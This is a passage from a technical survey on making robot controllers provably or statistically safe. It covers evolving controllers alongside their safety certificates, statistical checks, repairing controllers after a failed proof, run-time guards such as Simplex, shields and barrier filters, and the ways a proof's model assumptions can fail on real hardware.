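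After a number of generations, almost the whole population passed the check. The best safe program from six runs scored 1,195,559 points, compared with 910,091 for a program that Johnson wrote by hand. He calls his program basic, so it was not a strong baseline, but the safety rule did not prevent evolution from finding a good follower.

Like other interval methods, the analysis rejects some safe programs. If one statement moves the robot right when sensor 3 is active and the next moves it right when the sensor is inactive, the robot always moves one unit, but the analysis gives a range of 0 to 2. Evolution under such a check therefore favours programs that are easy to verify as well as safe.

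The guarantee also depends on what distance from the barrier counts as close. If the limit were 5 units, a robot 10 units away could move 6 units left while the barrier moved 5 units right, and the two would collide. Johnson ran a second analysis for robots further away, but the pass mark he describes uses only the analysis for close robots.

### Evolving a controller together with its certificate

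Johnson's programs set the robot's position directly. A robot with momentum needs a stronger argument, such as a certificate. In *Formal synthesis of analytic controllers*, Verdier (2020) evolved pairs of formulas, one for the controller and one for its certificate. A grammar lists the permitted building blocks, such as polynomials in the state variables. Evolution swaps and replaces parts of the formulas, and a separate optimiser tunes their constants.

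The certificate is a barrier function with one extra condition, taken from Lyapunov functions. Outside the goal region, wherever the function is zero or negative, its value must decrease at a fixed rate or faster, so the robot reaches the goal without leaving the safe region.

For each condition, the fitness has a graded part and a yes-or-no part. The graded part measures how badly the pair violates the condition at a sample of states. If a pair has no violations in the sample, the solver dReal checks it, and any counterexamples are added to the sample, as in the training of neural certificates. A pair gets the maximum fitness only when dReal has proved every condition.

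The robot driving towards a wall shows why this helps the search. Suppose evolution can vary the lowest permitted speed m in the rule v = max(m, d − 0.5), and the robot must stay between 0.4 and 1.2 metres from the wall. Evolution starts with m = 0, so the robot cannot reverse. The solver returns the counterexample d = 0.4 with w = −0.01, from which the robot moves to 0.39 metres. With this state in the sample, m = 0 misses the limit by a centimetre, m = −0.05 misses it by half a centimetre, and m = −0.1 meets it. The fitness now leads evolution towards reversing, whereas fitness based on random test runs would almost never do so.

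One of Verdier's test systems is the nonholonomic integrator, a standard mathematical model for vehicles that cannot move sideways. No continuous control law based only on the current state can bring this system to rest at a chosen point, so many known controllers for it contain sudden jumps. In seven of ten attempts, the search found a controller with a proof, after 20 minutes on average. Six of the seven controllers contained a jump. The other was

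first command = −0.52x + 1.47yz

second command = −0.17y − 5.77xz + 1.17z²

with rounded constants and both commands limited to between −1 and 1. It does not contradict the theory, because the task was only to reach a small region around the point. An engineer can read these two lines, and a very cheap processor can run them.

In *Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming*, Verdier and Mazo (2020) prefer such formulas to neural networks, which they consider less compact and harder to interpret. Other methods of automatic design produce enormous look-up tables. But Verdier and Mazo acknowledge that the search may fail to find a suitable controller even when one exists. For a voltage converter with two state variables, only three of Verdier's ten attempts succeeded within 200 generations. For a system with three variables whose controller receives only periodic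 readings, dReal exceeded its 20-second limit on every candidate in a generation, so the search had to stop.

### State machines, behaviour trees and swarms

Johnson suggests model checking as another source of fitness. A model checker checks every state a finite system can reach and, if it finds a forbidden one, returns a path to it. Model checking suits state machines, which switch between a few modes, and behaviour trees, which arrange conditions and actions in a tree that the robot re-evaluates many times a second. The model of the robot's surroundings must also have finitely many states, so the designer has to simplify them.

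For the wall robot, the designer might use three labels: "far" for more than half a metre from the wall, "near" for anything closer, and "touching". One state machine drives forward when far and stops when near. The label "near" does not record how near the robot is, so a push of a centimetre may lead to "touching", and the checker returns the path far, near, touching as a counterexample. Another state machine reverses at 0.3 metres per second when near. It passes because the robot moves three centimetres away from the wall per step, which is more than the strongest push can move it back.

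A machine that stops between 0.4 and 0.5 metres and reverses below 0.4 is safe, but with these labels the checker would reject it, because stopping when "near" might lead to a collision. A fourth label, with a boundary at 0.4 metres, removes the false alarm. But every extra label adds states to check, and evolution multiplies that computation by running the check on thousands of candidates.

Swarms make this much worse. If each of ten robots has five modes and 100 possible positions, the swarm has 500¹⁰ states, or about 10²⁷. A model that only counts how many robots are in each mode has 1,001 states. This is enough to check a rule such as "at least two robots are always searching", but not to detect collisions between robots, because the model leaves out their positions.

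### Evolution with a statistical check

A statistical check needs no readable or finite form, so it also works for ordinary neural networks. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, alternate it with evolution strategies:

1. Evolve a network on a small set of scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, and concentrate on those where it does worst.
2. Run the network on new random scenarios.
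3. If it breaks a safety rule or falls short of a promised reward in any of them, add those scenarios to the training set and evolve again.
4. Stop when a check finds no counterexample.

Each check is meant to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that the network fails in at most 1 per cent of scenarios (ε = δ = 1 per cent). The zero-failure bound would require 459 runs without a failure, but each check takes well over 1,000 runs.

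They also ran the safety part of the check on 25 published controllers for four simulated walking robots. Most of these controllers came from reinforcement learning, and only 6 of the 25 passed. Their own controller for a simulated humanoid passed, and its promised reward was higher than the average reported for any method they compared it with. The check supports only a failure rate of at most 1 per cent, although they write that the humanoid never falls. The humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes would almost certainly have passed too. Evolving the new controller took about 10,900 processor-core hours, while the reinforcement-learning methods needed 5 to 20 hours on a graphics processor.

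*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) uses the same kind of loop and explains that evolution strategies work in it even when the controller acts very frequently, because they score whole runs. Reinforcement learning has trouble in that case because consecutive states are nearly identical.

### Enlarging the region step by step

In August 2026, Curcio and colleagues added an outer loop that enlarges the set of starting states, which produced the regions 6.14 and 224 times as large as the certified ones. The loop starts from an ellipsoid around the target state, in which a simple linear controller is provably safe for a linear model of the robot. Once an evolved network passes the check there, the software stretches the ellipsoid along one axis and repeats the training and checking. If no network passes, it returns to the last network that passed, fixes that axis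 and tries the next. The process ends when all the axes are fixed, four for the cart and pole and twelve for the quadrotor.

Spread evenly over the axes, both enlargements come to a factor of about 1.57 per axis.

The table shows the percentage of simulated runs that broke a safety rule. The baselines, all trained with randomised physics, are versions of SAC, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

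| Controller | Cart and pole, certified region | Cart and pole, enlarged | Quadrotor, certified region | Quadrotor, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved with checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SAC | 13.66 | 20.20 | 8.58 | 18.69 |
| SAC with a Lyapunov-based reward | 2.57 | 7.20 | 5.26 | 14.95 |
| SAC with penalties for violations | 2.55 | 7.06 | 47.62 | 54.05 |
| SAC correcting the linear controller | 4.97 | 8.35 | 14.60 | 40.65 |

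Every baseline failed the check, even in the smaller regions. But the evolved quadrotor controller took 14 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, while each baseline had about 10 hours on one core. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the difference comes from the checks rather than the extra computing.

Checking only the enlarged region could also have missed failures near the hover point. The quadrotor's certified region, which surrounds that point, makes up only 0.45 per cent of the enlarged region, so a network could fail from every start in the certified region and still meet the 1 per cent limit overall. The separate check on the certified region rules this out.

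### Outside the training simulator

Curcio and colleagues then flew a real quadrotor between waypoints in an indoor cage, with and without a powerful fan blowing. The linear controller was slower than the evolved ones in still air and failed in the wind. Its proof covers a linear model with no wind and no modelling errors, so the failure does not contradict it. Both evolved networks completed the course in the wind, although neither had a proof. The one trained with noise in its sensor readings and commands flew more smoothly.

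Passing the statistical check in the training simulator did not guarantee that a network would work elsewhere. The team saved the networks from the first stage of the process, which had passed the check on the certified region. In Gazebo, a more detailed simulator that the drone's manufacturer had set up, neither first-stage network completed the course, but the final networks did. On the real cart and pole, the first-stage network trained without noise could not keep the pole balanced.

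Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large safe region is essential for moving from simulation to hardware. The evidence is weak because the final networks had also trained for longer and the hardware tests were few. Another possible explanation is that each new waypoint suddenly changed the quadrotor's distance from its target, which may have put it outside the region where the first-stage networks had passed the check. In that case, the check would have covered the wrong starting states for the task.

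### Repeated checks

A loop that keeps checking until something passes gives bad controllers many chances. With δ = 1 per cent, a controller that fails slightly too often can have a 1 per cent chance of passing one check. If N such controllers come up for checking, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ

which is close to Nδ while Nδ is small. It is 10 per cent after 10 attempts and 39 per cent after 50. The correctness proof in *SMC-ES* applies the guarantee for a single check to whichever controller finally passes, without allowing for the earlier attempts.

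Repeated attempts have a fairly small effect on the failure rate that a pass supports, because much worse controllers still have almost no chance of passing. After 50 attempts with 459 runs each, a pass supports a failure rate of at most 1.84 per cent instead of 1 per cent, at the same overall confidence. The longer check of 1,000 runs gives more protection, since a controller with a 1 per cent failure rate passes it only about once in 23,000 tries. The total risk of accepting such a controller would stay below 1 per cent for more than 200 attempts. The published results therefore probably hold, provided that the curriculum study used an equally long check. Anyone who repeated the loop with the minimum of 459 runs and still claimed a 1 per cent limit at the same confidence would be overstating the result.

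*Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) gives an exact correction, which is to make the checks longer as the attempts add up. One version allows attempt number k a risk of

6δ / (π²k²)

of passing a bad controller. These risks add up to δ, however many attempts there are. With ε = δ = 1 per cent, the first check needs 511 clean runs, the tenth 971 and the hundredth 1,432. Every check must use new random runs.

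Proofs from a sound verifier need no such correction, because a sound verifier never proves a false claim about the model, however many candidates are tried. But real verifiers have bugs, and a search that rewards proofs will tend to keep any candidate that gets a false proof through a bug, just as evolution kept simulated creatures that exploited errors in the simulator.

### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

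Retraining a controller can introduce new faults. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative, ReachECO, which changes only the commands that prevent a safety proof. It works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and give one fixed command in each. The team used a kind of network that is trained in the ordinary way but is exactly equivalent to a digital circuit of this form.

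The command to change may lie well before the collision. A car that is about to hit an obstacle may already be going too fast for its brakes to help. ReachECO therefore works backwards from the danger:

1. Calculate the reachable set forwards until part of it might enter the unsafe region at the next step.
2. Look for another command that keeps the robot safe from there.
3. If there is none, go back one step and look for a command that allows a safe continuation one step longer. Repeat this as often as necessary.
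4. Choose one command for each cell so that all the repairs work together, staying close to the original controller.
5. Recalculate the reachable set from the earliest step that the changes affect.

The fourth step is necessary because two repairs may need different commands in the same cell. When they do, ReachECO has to look for a different or earlier repair. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends, either with a certified controller or with the answer "unknown".

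They repaired five controllers for a car following another car, and proved that none would cause a rear-end collision from the permitted starting states. Given only the definition of a collision, ReachECO took 19 seconds on average and changed about 13 per cent of the cells. The controllers' average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Retraining controllers of the same type on counterexamples also led to a proof, but it changed 97 per cent of the cells, even though the team had given the software a description of the states from which a collision was unavoidable. When they tried another retraining method without this information, none of the controllers avoided collisions in every test run.

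ReachECO also certified three controllers for a docking task from the ARCH comparison, where no tool had proved the full spacecraft docking problem. These controllers differed from the original, so the result does not settle that problem, but it suggests that a suitable controller design can make a proof much easier. One of the three needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a per cent of the total.

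A simulated car steering around obstacles showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier reported a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. The warning may have been a false alarm, or the original controller may have had a rare fault, since 1,000 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3 per cent. Kresse and colleagues could not tell which, but this no longer mattered for the repaired controller, because a small change was enough for the proof to succeed.

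The method has been practical only for systems with few variables, and looking many steps ahead takes a lot of computation. For the largest set of starting states in the car-following task, some repairs required looking at least 11 steps ahead. With 11 possible commands at each step, this took too long, so the team restricted ReachECO to full braking. That works for a car following another car, but few robots have one command that is always the safest.

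### Proof as a fitness function

Advocates of formal verification as a fitness function made a general case for it in 2026, based on speed and coverage. A proof covers every situation in the model before the candidate has done anything, whereas a test run covers only one situation and natural selection can take an animal's whole lifetime to expose a weakness. Nobody has to trust the process that produced the candidate, whether evolution or a language model, because other people can check the proof.

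Combining evolution with proof already works for some software. CryptOpt evolves fast machine code for cryptography, and a checker that has been proved correct confirms that the selected code computes the same function as the original program.

For robots, the speed advantage often disappears. Johnson's analysis covered only 20 statements, so checking 50 programs in each of 100 generations was easy. The certificate for a neural network controller balancing a cart and pole took 21 hours to check, and at that rate the same 5,000 checks would take 12 years in sequence. Verdier therefore tests candidates on samples first and sends only the promising ones to the solver.

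Robots also lack a complete specification like CryptOpt's, which fixes the correct output for every input. A robot's safety rules usually state only what must not happen, and a search can satisfy them in useless or harmful ways. For the wall robot, the command v = −0.7 at every distance provably satisfies □ (d > 0), because the robot backs away from the wall forever. Adding ◇ (d < 0.7) forces it to approach the wall once. After that it can reverse at full speed into whatever is behind it, and the proof will still succeed because the plant model contains only one wall.

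## Guarding an unproved controller at run time

Many controllers are too large to verify, or change too often to re-verify after every change. Developers can leave such a controller unproved and put a run-time guard, a small checked component, between it and the motors. The guard lets safe commands through and overrides the others. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that verifying the guard gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that changing the main controller does not require a new proof.

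The main controller can even be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A guard called Auto GCAS predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

### Switching to a backup in time

Auto GCAS is an example of the Simplex architecture, which has three parts: the unproved main controller, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that decides which controller runs the machine. The monitor must switch while the backup can still recover, so it keeps the machine inside a set of states that is invariant when the backup is in control.

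For the robot driving towards a wall, the reversing rule v = d − 0.5 can serve as the backup, because it keeps the robot between 0.4 and 1.2 metres from the wall. Before each command from a learned controller reaches the wheels, the monitor calculates where the command could take the robot, allowing for a centimetre of disturbance either way. If the robot could leave the safe range, the monitor uses the backup's command instead, so the robot stays within the range whatever the learned controller does. For example, if the robot is at 0.45 metres and the controller commands 0.7 metres per second, the robot could end up at 0.37 metres, so the monitor switches to the backup.

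*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a traditional design in which the backup stays in control permanently after a switch. The paper proposes a version that hands control back and retrains the network on its mistakes. Returning control too readily can cause a new problem. If the wall robot's network keeps commanding 0.7 metres per second, the robot lurches forward seven centimetres, backs away for about a second and a half, and lurches forward again.

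When a machine has many state variables, engineers often cannot calculate a large invariant set in advance. The monitor can instead simulate the backup from the predicted next state and check that the machine safely reaches a small set already proved invariant. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that the backup itself can then be unproved. The monitor checks each plan the backup proposes, and if a new plan fails, the machine follows the last one that passed. This prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16s, even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still builds on Simplex, using reachable sets calculated during operation to decide when to switch controllers.

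### Removing forbidden actions

A shield works from a finite model of the robot and its surroundings and rules out individual actions. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how software computes one:

1. Mark every unsafe state as dangerous.
2. Also mark every state from which the surroundings can force the robot into a dangerous state, whatever the robot does.
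3. Repeat the second step until it adds no new states.
4. In each remaining state, allow only the actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give the example of a shield for a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. An open valve lets in one or two litres per second, up to one litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add six litres. It also keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose three litres before the valve may open again. The software derived both limits from a model with 602 states.

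Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if some behaviour the model allows could then lead to a violation.

If every action carries some risk, a shield can instead allow those whose risk stays within a limit, but the controller's total risk can still exceed that limit. Könighofer and colleagues describe a case in which one action has a 10 per cent chance of disaster and another has none. A shield with a 10 per cent limit over four steps allows the risky action at every step, because the robot could always choose the safe one afterwards. A controller that takes the risky action four times in a row fails in 34 per cent of runs.

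Shields can handle models with billions of states, but finite models grow with every added variable, as Hamilton-Jacobi grids do. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that tools for building finite models often took hours on simple four-variable systems and typically produced models too coarse to be useful or too large to analyse. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates current software on small grid worlds.

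### Making the smallest safe change

A barrier-function filter corrects a command instead of replacing it. It uses a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, the opposite sign from the barrier functions used as proofs. At every step, the filter picks the command u closest to the one the controller asked for, subject to

h(next x) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x) for every permitted disturbance.

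The decay rate γ, between 0 and 1, limits how much of the remaining margin the robot may use in one step. If h starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative.

To keep the wall robot 0.1 metres clear of the wall, take h(d) = d − 0.1 and γ = 0.1. The worst disturbance moves the robot a centimetre closer, so the condition is

d − 0.1v − 0.01 − 0.1 ≥ 0.9(d − 0.1)

which simplifies to

v ≤ d − 0.2.

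The original rule, v = max(0, d − 0.5), already stays within this limit until the robot is 0.2 metres from the wall. On the sloping floor, a robot that starts at 1.0 metre passes that point at step 48. The limit is then negative, so the filter makes the robot drive backwards, slowly at first. At step 68, when the unguarded robot hits the wall, the guarded one is still 11 centimetres from it. The guarded robot approaches 0.1 metres but never passes it, because at that distance it reverses by a centimetre per step, which cancels the movement caused by the slope.

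The same limit protects against a much worse controller. If a faulty network always commands 0.7 metres per second, the filter starts to slow the robot at 0.9 metres. With a larger decay rate, the filter would intervene later. With γ = 1, it would not correct the original rule until 0.11 metres, which leaves less room for error.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flights with such a filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. In September 2024 the filter completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot tried to exceed the limits. That is a demanding test, but the filter has not yet been tested with a neural network controlling this aircraft. Fourteen successes in random trials would support only the claim that the failure rate is at most 19 per cent, so the case for the filter also depends on its proof.

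### What has to be proved instead of the network

The proof must cover everything the guard relies on, but it no longer has to cover the network. The backup must keep the robot safe from every state in the safe set, and a filter must always have a permitted command to choose. The switching rule must switch to the backup before the robot leaves the set, the guard's code must match its design and finish on time, and sensor errors must stay within the bounds the proof assumes.

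Suppose the wall robot's range sensor reads 0.1 metres too far. The filter then enforces v ≤ (d + 0.1) − 0.2, which is d − 0.1. In the worst case this gives

next d = d − 0.1(d − 0.1) − 0.01 = 0.9d

and the guaranteed clearance is zero. Each centimetre of sensor error costs a centimetre of clearance, and with an error above 0.1 metres the robot can hit the wall. If engineers know that the error never exceeds 0.1 metres, they can subtract it from every reading. The clearance is then safe, but a robot with an accurate sensor will stay at least 0.2 metres from the wall.

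A guard that acts too late is also dangerous. If the filter misses one step at 0.11 metres and lets through a command of 0.7 metres per second, the robot could end up three centimetres from the wall. Two missed steps in a row would cause a collision.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) faced these requirements on real hardware in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. They evolved a network with 769 parameters to balance a pendulum on a rotating arm, with a simple linear controller as the backup. Their monitor calculates an instability index from the angles and speeds, switches to the backup when the index reaches 1, and switches back to the network when it falls below 0.1. It also checks for late commands. After a strong push, the evolved network was losing control of the pendulum, and the backup recovered it.

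This guard is well tested but not fully proved. The team estimated the region from which the backup can recover, then simulated the backup from points on the region's edge, varying the model parameters by 5 per cent. They found no failures, but acknowledge that sampling cannot guarantee there are none. The monitor also checks the current state instead of the predicted one, so a very bad command could in principle put the pendulum beyond recovery in a single step. This is partly because there is so little time for checks, as the longest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.976 milliseconds and the limit was 4.

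The same team added a run-time guard to a wheeled rover that a reinforcement-learning network drove along a corridor. As obstacles got closer, the guard limited the speed to 1.5 and then 1 metre per second, then stopped the rover. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the guard triggered a stop within the laser scanner's 100-millisecond cycle. At its top speed of 3 metres per second, the rover would travel 30 centimetres in that time before starting to brake. The team chose the speed limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor.

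On both machines, the network and the guard run on the same chip but in separate virtual machines, which keeps a fault or an intruder on the network's side from reaching the guard.

### A verified safety controller on a farm

Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro (2025), in *A Verification Methodology for Safety Assurance of RAS*, applied formal verification to the guard of a robot that treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light, which can injure people's eyes. They began with a hazard analysis and derived the required response to each person the robot detects:

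| Person | Green zone | Yellow zone | Red zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | sound alarm | sound alarm, slow down | light off, stop |
| Untrained | sound alarm, slow down | light off, stop | light off, stop |

The safety controller was modelled as a set of state machines, and a model checker proved that every response comes within two time units of a detection. The check took a few seconds. The proof assumes that at most one detection arrives per time unit.

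The proof covers only what happens after the robot detects someone. The team could test but not prove the neural network that finds people in the camera images. Its accuracy was 94 per cent, well above the 70 per cent that the risk analysis required. But if the network misses a person, the safety controller won't respond to them. If it labels an untrained person in the yellow zone as trained, the controller responds as proved for a trained person, by sounding the alarm, slowing the robot and leaving the light on.

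Adam and colleagues also use run-time monitors, which check whether the robot meets its requirements while it works. Engineers write each requirement in structured English, and software turns it into C code. If a monitor detects an actual or potential violation, it triggers a response such as stopping the robot.

### Monitors that learn what is normal

A monitor generated from a requirement checks a stated rule, while a learned anomaly monitor estimates how unusual a camera image or sensor reading is compared with its training data. Learned monitors can warn of problems that nobody wrote a rule for, but they provide no guarantees. They may flag a harmless scene because it is unfamiliar, miss a danger in a familiar scene, or warn too late for the backup to recover.

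Developers can still connect such a monitor to a proved guard, provided the monitor can only request the backup and never block it. If the monitor misses an anomaly, the guard's protection still holds, and a false alarm only wastes time.

A guard that is a learned network also needs statistical evidence. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) presents a filter that works from camera images, for hazards that are hard to describe in equations. The controller it had to correct had learned from both safe and unsafe demonstrations, and avoided collisions in only 41 per cent of simulated runs. The study measures the filter's safety rate and how much it changes the controller's commands, so the evidence for the filter is statistical, like other test results.

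### When the guard gets in the way

A guard can keep a robot safe but still disrupt its task by intervening unnecessarily. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and one pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. To find out how late the system could act, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Under the resulting design rule, an intervention is a nuisance unless it comes in the last 1.5 seconds before recovery becomes impossible.

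Barrier filters can also change where a robot ends up. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) list endless cycles, runaway motion and unwanted resting points among the possible effects. For example, a robot may stop behind an obstacle because the filter cancels every move towards the goal. They show that tuning the controller and filter together can remove some of these resting points in simulated obstacle avoidance.

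Making the smallest correction at each step can still lead to a large total correction. In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, Autenrieb and Spiller (2026) trained a network to predict how much future intervention each correction would lead to. In a simulated collision-avoidance task, this halved the total intervention over 100 new starting conditions. The filter still strictly enforces the barrier condition, so safety does not depend on the network's predictions.

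Banning all risk can also make a controller perform worse. In one of Könighofer and colleagues' simulations, a drone delivers packages among buildings in gusty wind. A zero-risk shield sent it on a long detour. Shields that allowed a risk of 3 or 5 per cent let it fly between the buildings, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with the zero-risk shield or no shield.

There is less evidence from physical robots. Nesti and colleagues give no intervention rates for their pendulum or rover. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, the override left the success rate unchanged, but the real-robot trial was too small to rule out a fairly large drop.

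Intervention rates also matter because a filter can hide a controller's faults, which *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026) calls filter masking. The wall robot's faulty network always commands full speed, but the filter prevents every collision, so anyone who looked only at collisions would think the network had learned to be careful. Developers can detect masking by calculating the filter's corrections without applying them. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026) did this for simulated vehicles and found a correction level of 1.3 per cent for a controller trained with the barrier condition, compared with 10.0 and 1.9 per cent for two baselines.

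### Robots that cannot simply stop

Stopping works as a backup for a rover, but a humanoid that freezes in mid-stride falls over. The backup can instead be a safe movement. Hobbs and colleagues point out that an aeroplane can circle and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit. For a humanoid, the backup might be a few steps to reach a stable stance. Barrier filters already exist for walking robots and exoskeletons.

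The objection still holds, because someone must show from which states those steps will succeed. Each footfall changes the forces on the robot, and Shen and Chou's reachability work left the problem of contact open. A backup that can recover from any permitted push is nearly a complete walking controller, so it loses the simplicity that made the design attractive. Checking the backup's plans at run time avoids a proof in advance but requires an accurate contact model, and an unexpected shove may make the last checked plan useless. A controlled fall could limit damage to the robot but could still injure a child standing next to it.

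### Hazards outside the guard's model

The wall robot's filter can back the robot into a person, because its model also contains only one wall. Adding a second wall to the model helps only if there is enough room. With the same clearance and decay rate for both walls, no speed satisfies both conditions when the walls are less than 0.4 metres apart, even if the robot has no width. Engineers therefore have to prove that the conditions are correct and that they can all be met at once.

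*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a filter with an incomplete set of rules on a quadrotor following a path. The quadrotor never broke the limits the filter covered, but it broke others on 12.6 per cent of steps.

The same study found that retraining a controller can undermine its guard even when the guard is unchanged. The study's filter predicts the robot's motion with a learned model and adds a safety margin for the model's errors. Engineers might set that margin using data from one controller, but another controller takes the robot into situations where the model may be less accurate. A fixed margin covered the model's errors 95 per cent of the time for some trained controllers but only 0.3 per cent of the time for others.

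## What a proof takes for granted

A correct proof shows what a robot will do if its body, sensors and software behave as the model assumes. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, measured what can happen when those assumptions fail. They trained twelve small networks to steer a one-tenth-scale racing car around a right-angled corner between two hallways, using 21 distance readings from a laser scanner (LiDAR). For seven of the twelve, a reachability tool called Verisig proved that the car stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range. The team then drove the car ten times with each network in a real hallway of the same dimensions, and ten more times with most of the reflective surfaces covered.

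| Controllers | Crash-free runs, surfaces covered | Crash-free runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

In the unmodified hallway, one verified controller crashed in all ten runs and another in eight. When a laser ray bounces off a shiny surface, the scanner detects no obstacle in that direction, so the wall seems to have a gap. The model used in the proofs did not include these reflections.

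Once the surfaces were covered, the verified controllers avoided a crash in 91 per cent of runs and the others in 90 per cent. These results do not support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour in those runs. The training algorithm mattered far more. In the unmodified hallway, the six controllers trained with TD3 got through 54 of 60 runs, while the six trained with its predecessor, DDPG, got through 22.

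### Friction, wear and delay

The model of the racing car also left out sideways slip, because most tools cannot handle the arctangent in the slip formula. Ivanov and colleagues saw no significant loss of accuracy at the car's 2.4 metres per second, but the car can go more than seven times as fast, and tyres slip more at higher speeds. Such simplifications are common. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* assumes that a four-legged robot's walking software completes every half-second movement as commanded. The linear controller that failed in front of a fan had a valid proof, but only for a model without wind.

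The importance of an omission depends on how it affects the robot's motion. The reversing wall robot, with the rule v = d − 0.5, provably stays between 0.4 and 1.2 metres from the wall. If worn wheels deliver only 80 per cent of the commanded speed, the sloping floor can hold the robot at 0.375 metres, slightly outside the proved range. The slope could push it into the wall only if the wheels delivered less than 20 per cent of the commanded speed.

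Delay is more dangerous. If the robot starts at 1.2 metres on the same slope and each command uses a distance reading half a second old, it comes within 0.34 metres of the wall. With readings one second old, it hits the wall at step 18, because it is still responding to distances from when it was further away.

### Turning recorded errors into a bound

Engineers can allow for model errors by widening the disturbance w. To find out by how much, they can drive the robot, compare each new position with the model's prediction, and record the largest error in each run. The next run may produce a larger error than any recorded so far, so they can use conformal prediction to turn the recorded errors into a limit that holds with a stated probability.

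Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, give the standard formula. Sort the errors from N runs from smallest to largest, and take as the limit q the error in position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The error in a new run is at most q with probability at least 1 − α. The errors may follow any distribution, but the runs must be exchangeable, which means that every order of the N + 1 runs is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

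With 99 recorded runs and α = 5 per cent, k is 95. Suppose the 95th smallest error is 8 millimetres. The reversing robot moves to 0.9d + 0.05 plus the error, so if no error exceeds 8 millimetres, it provably stays at least 0.42 metres from the wall. A new run therefore keeps that distance with probability at least 95 per cent.

The guarantee is now statistical. The distance is still proved from the error limit, but the limit may fail in one run out of 20, and the proof does not cover those runs. The 95 per cent is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineers might have recorded. About one set in 20 gives a limit that holds in fewer than 91 per cent of new runs. Conformal prediction, like testing, needs more runs for a stronger guarantee, and a 99.9 per cent guarantee needs at least 999.

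Engineers could support a collision rate with less work by testing the controller directly. By the zero-failure bound, 99 crash-free runs would support a rate of at most 3 per cent without any model. But engineers can reuse an error limit to prove other rules about the same controller. They cannot safely reuse it for a new controller, which may visit states where the model is less accurate, as happened with the quadrotor filter's fixed margin.

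Using one error per run avoids counting related time steps as separate trials. Engineers can instead set a limit for each step, but to keep the total risk over 100 steps at 5 per cent, each limit can have only a 0.05 per cent chance of failing, which requires at least 1,999 runs.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) applies the idea when engineers have no plant model. It learns a model from data, adds conformal margins to the predicted states, and uses a neural network verifier to check that the widened states remain safe.

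### What the camera shows

A rule such as "stop if a person is ahead" is hard even to state for a controller that works from images. A verifier needs a precondition on the inputs, and no equation describes which combinations of pixels show a person.

One solution is to leave out the images and assume a limit on the error in the vision system's estimates. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, treat that error as an adversary, alongside the physical disturbances. They applied this to an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, with a network that estimates its position and heading from a wing-mounted camera. The aircraft provably stays within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds if the estimation errors stay within limits that cover 99.68 per cent of the errors in a test set. If the limits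 are widened to cover 99.7 per cent, the proof fails, although other controller settings are still safe.

That coverage is per image. At ten images a second, a 20-second run uses 200 images, and if their errors were independent, the chance that at least one falls outside the limits would be 47 per cent. An error outside the limits would not necessarily push the aircraft off the runway, but the proof would no longer apply to that run. The test images also came from a flight simulator.

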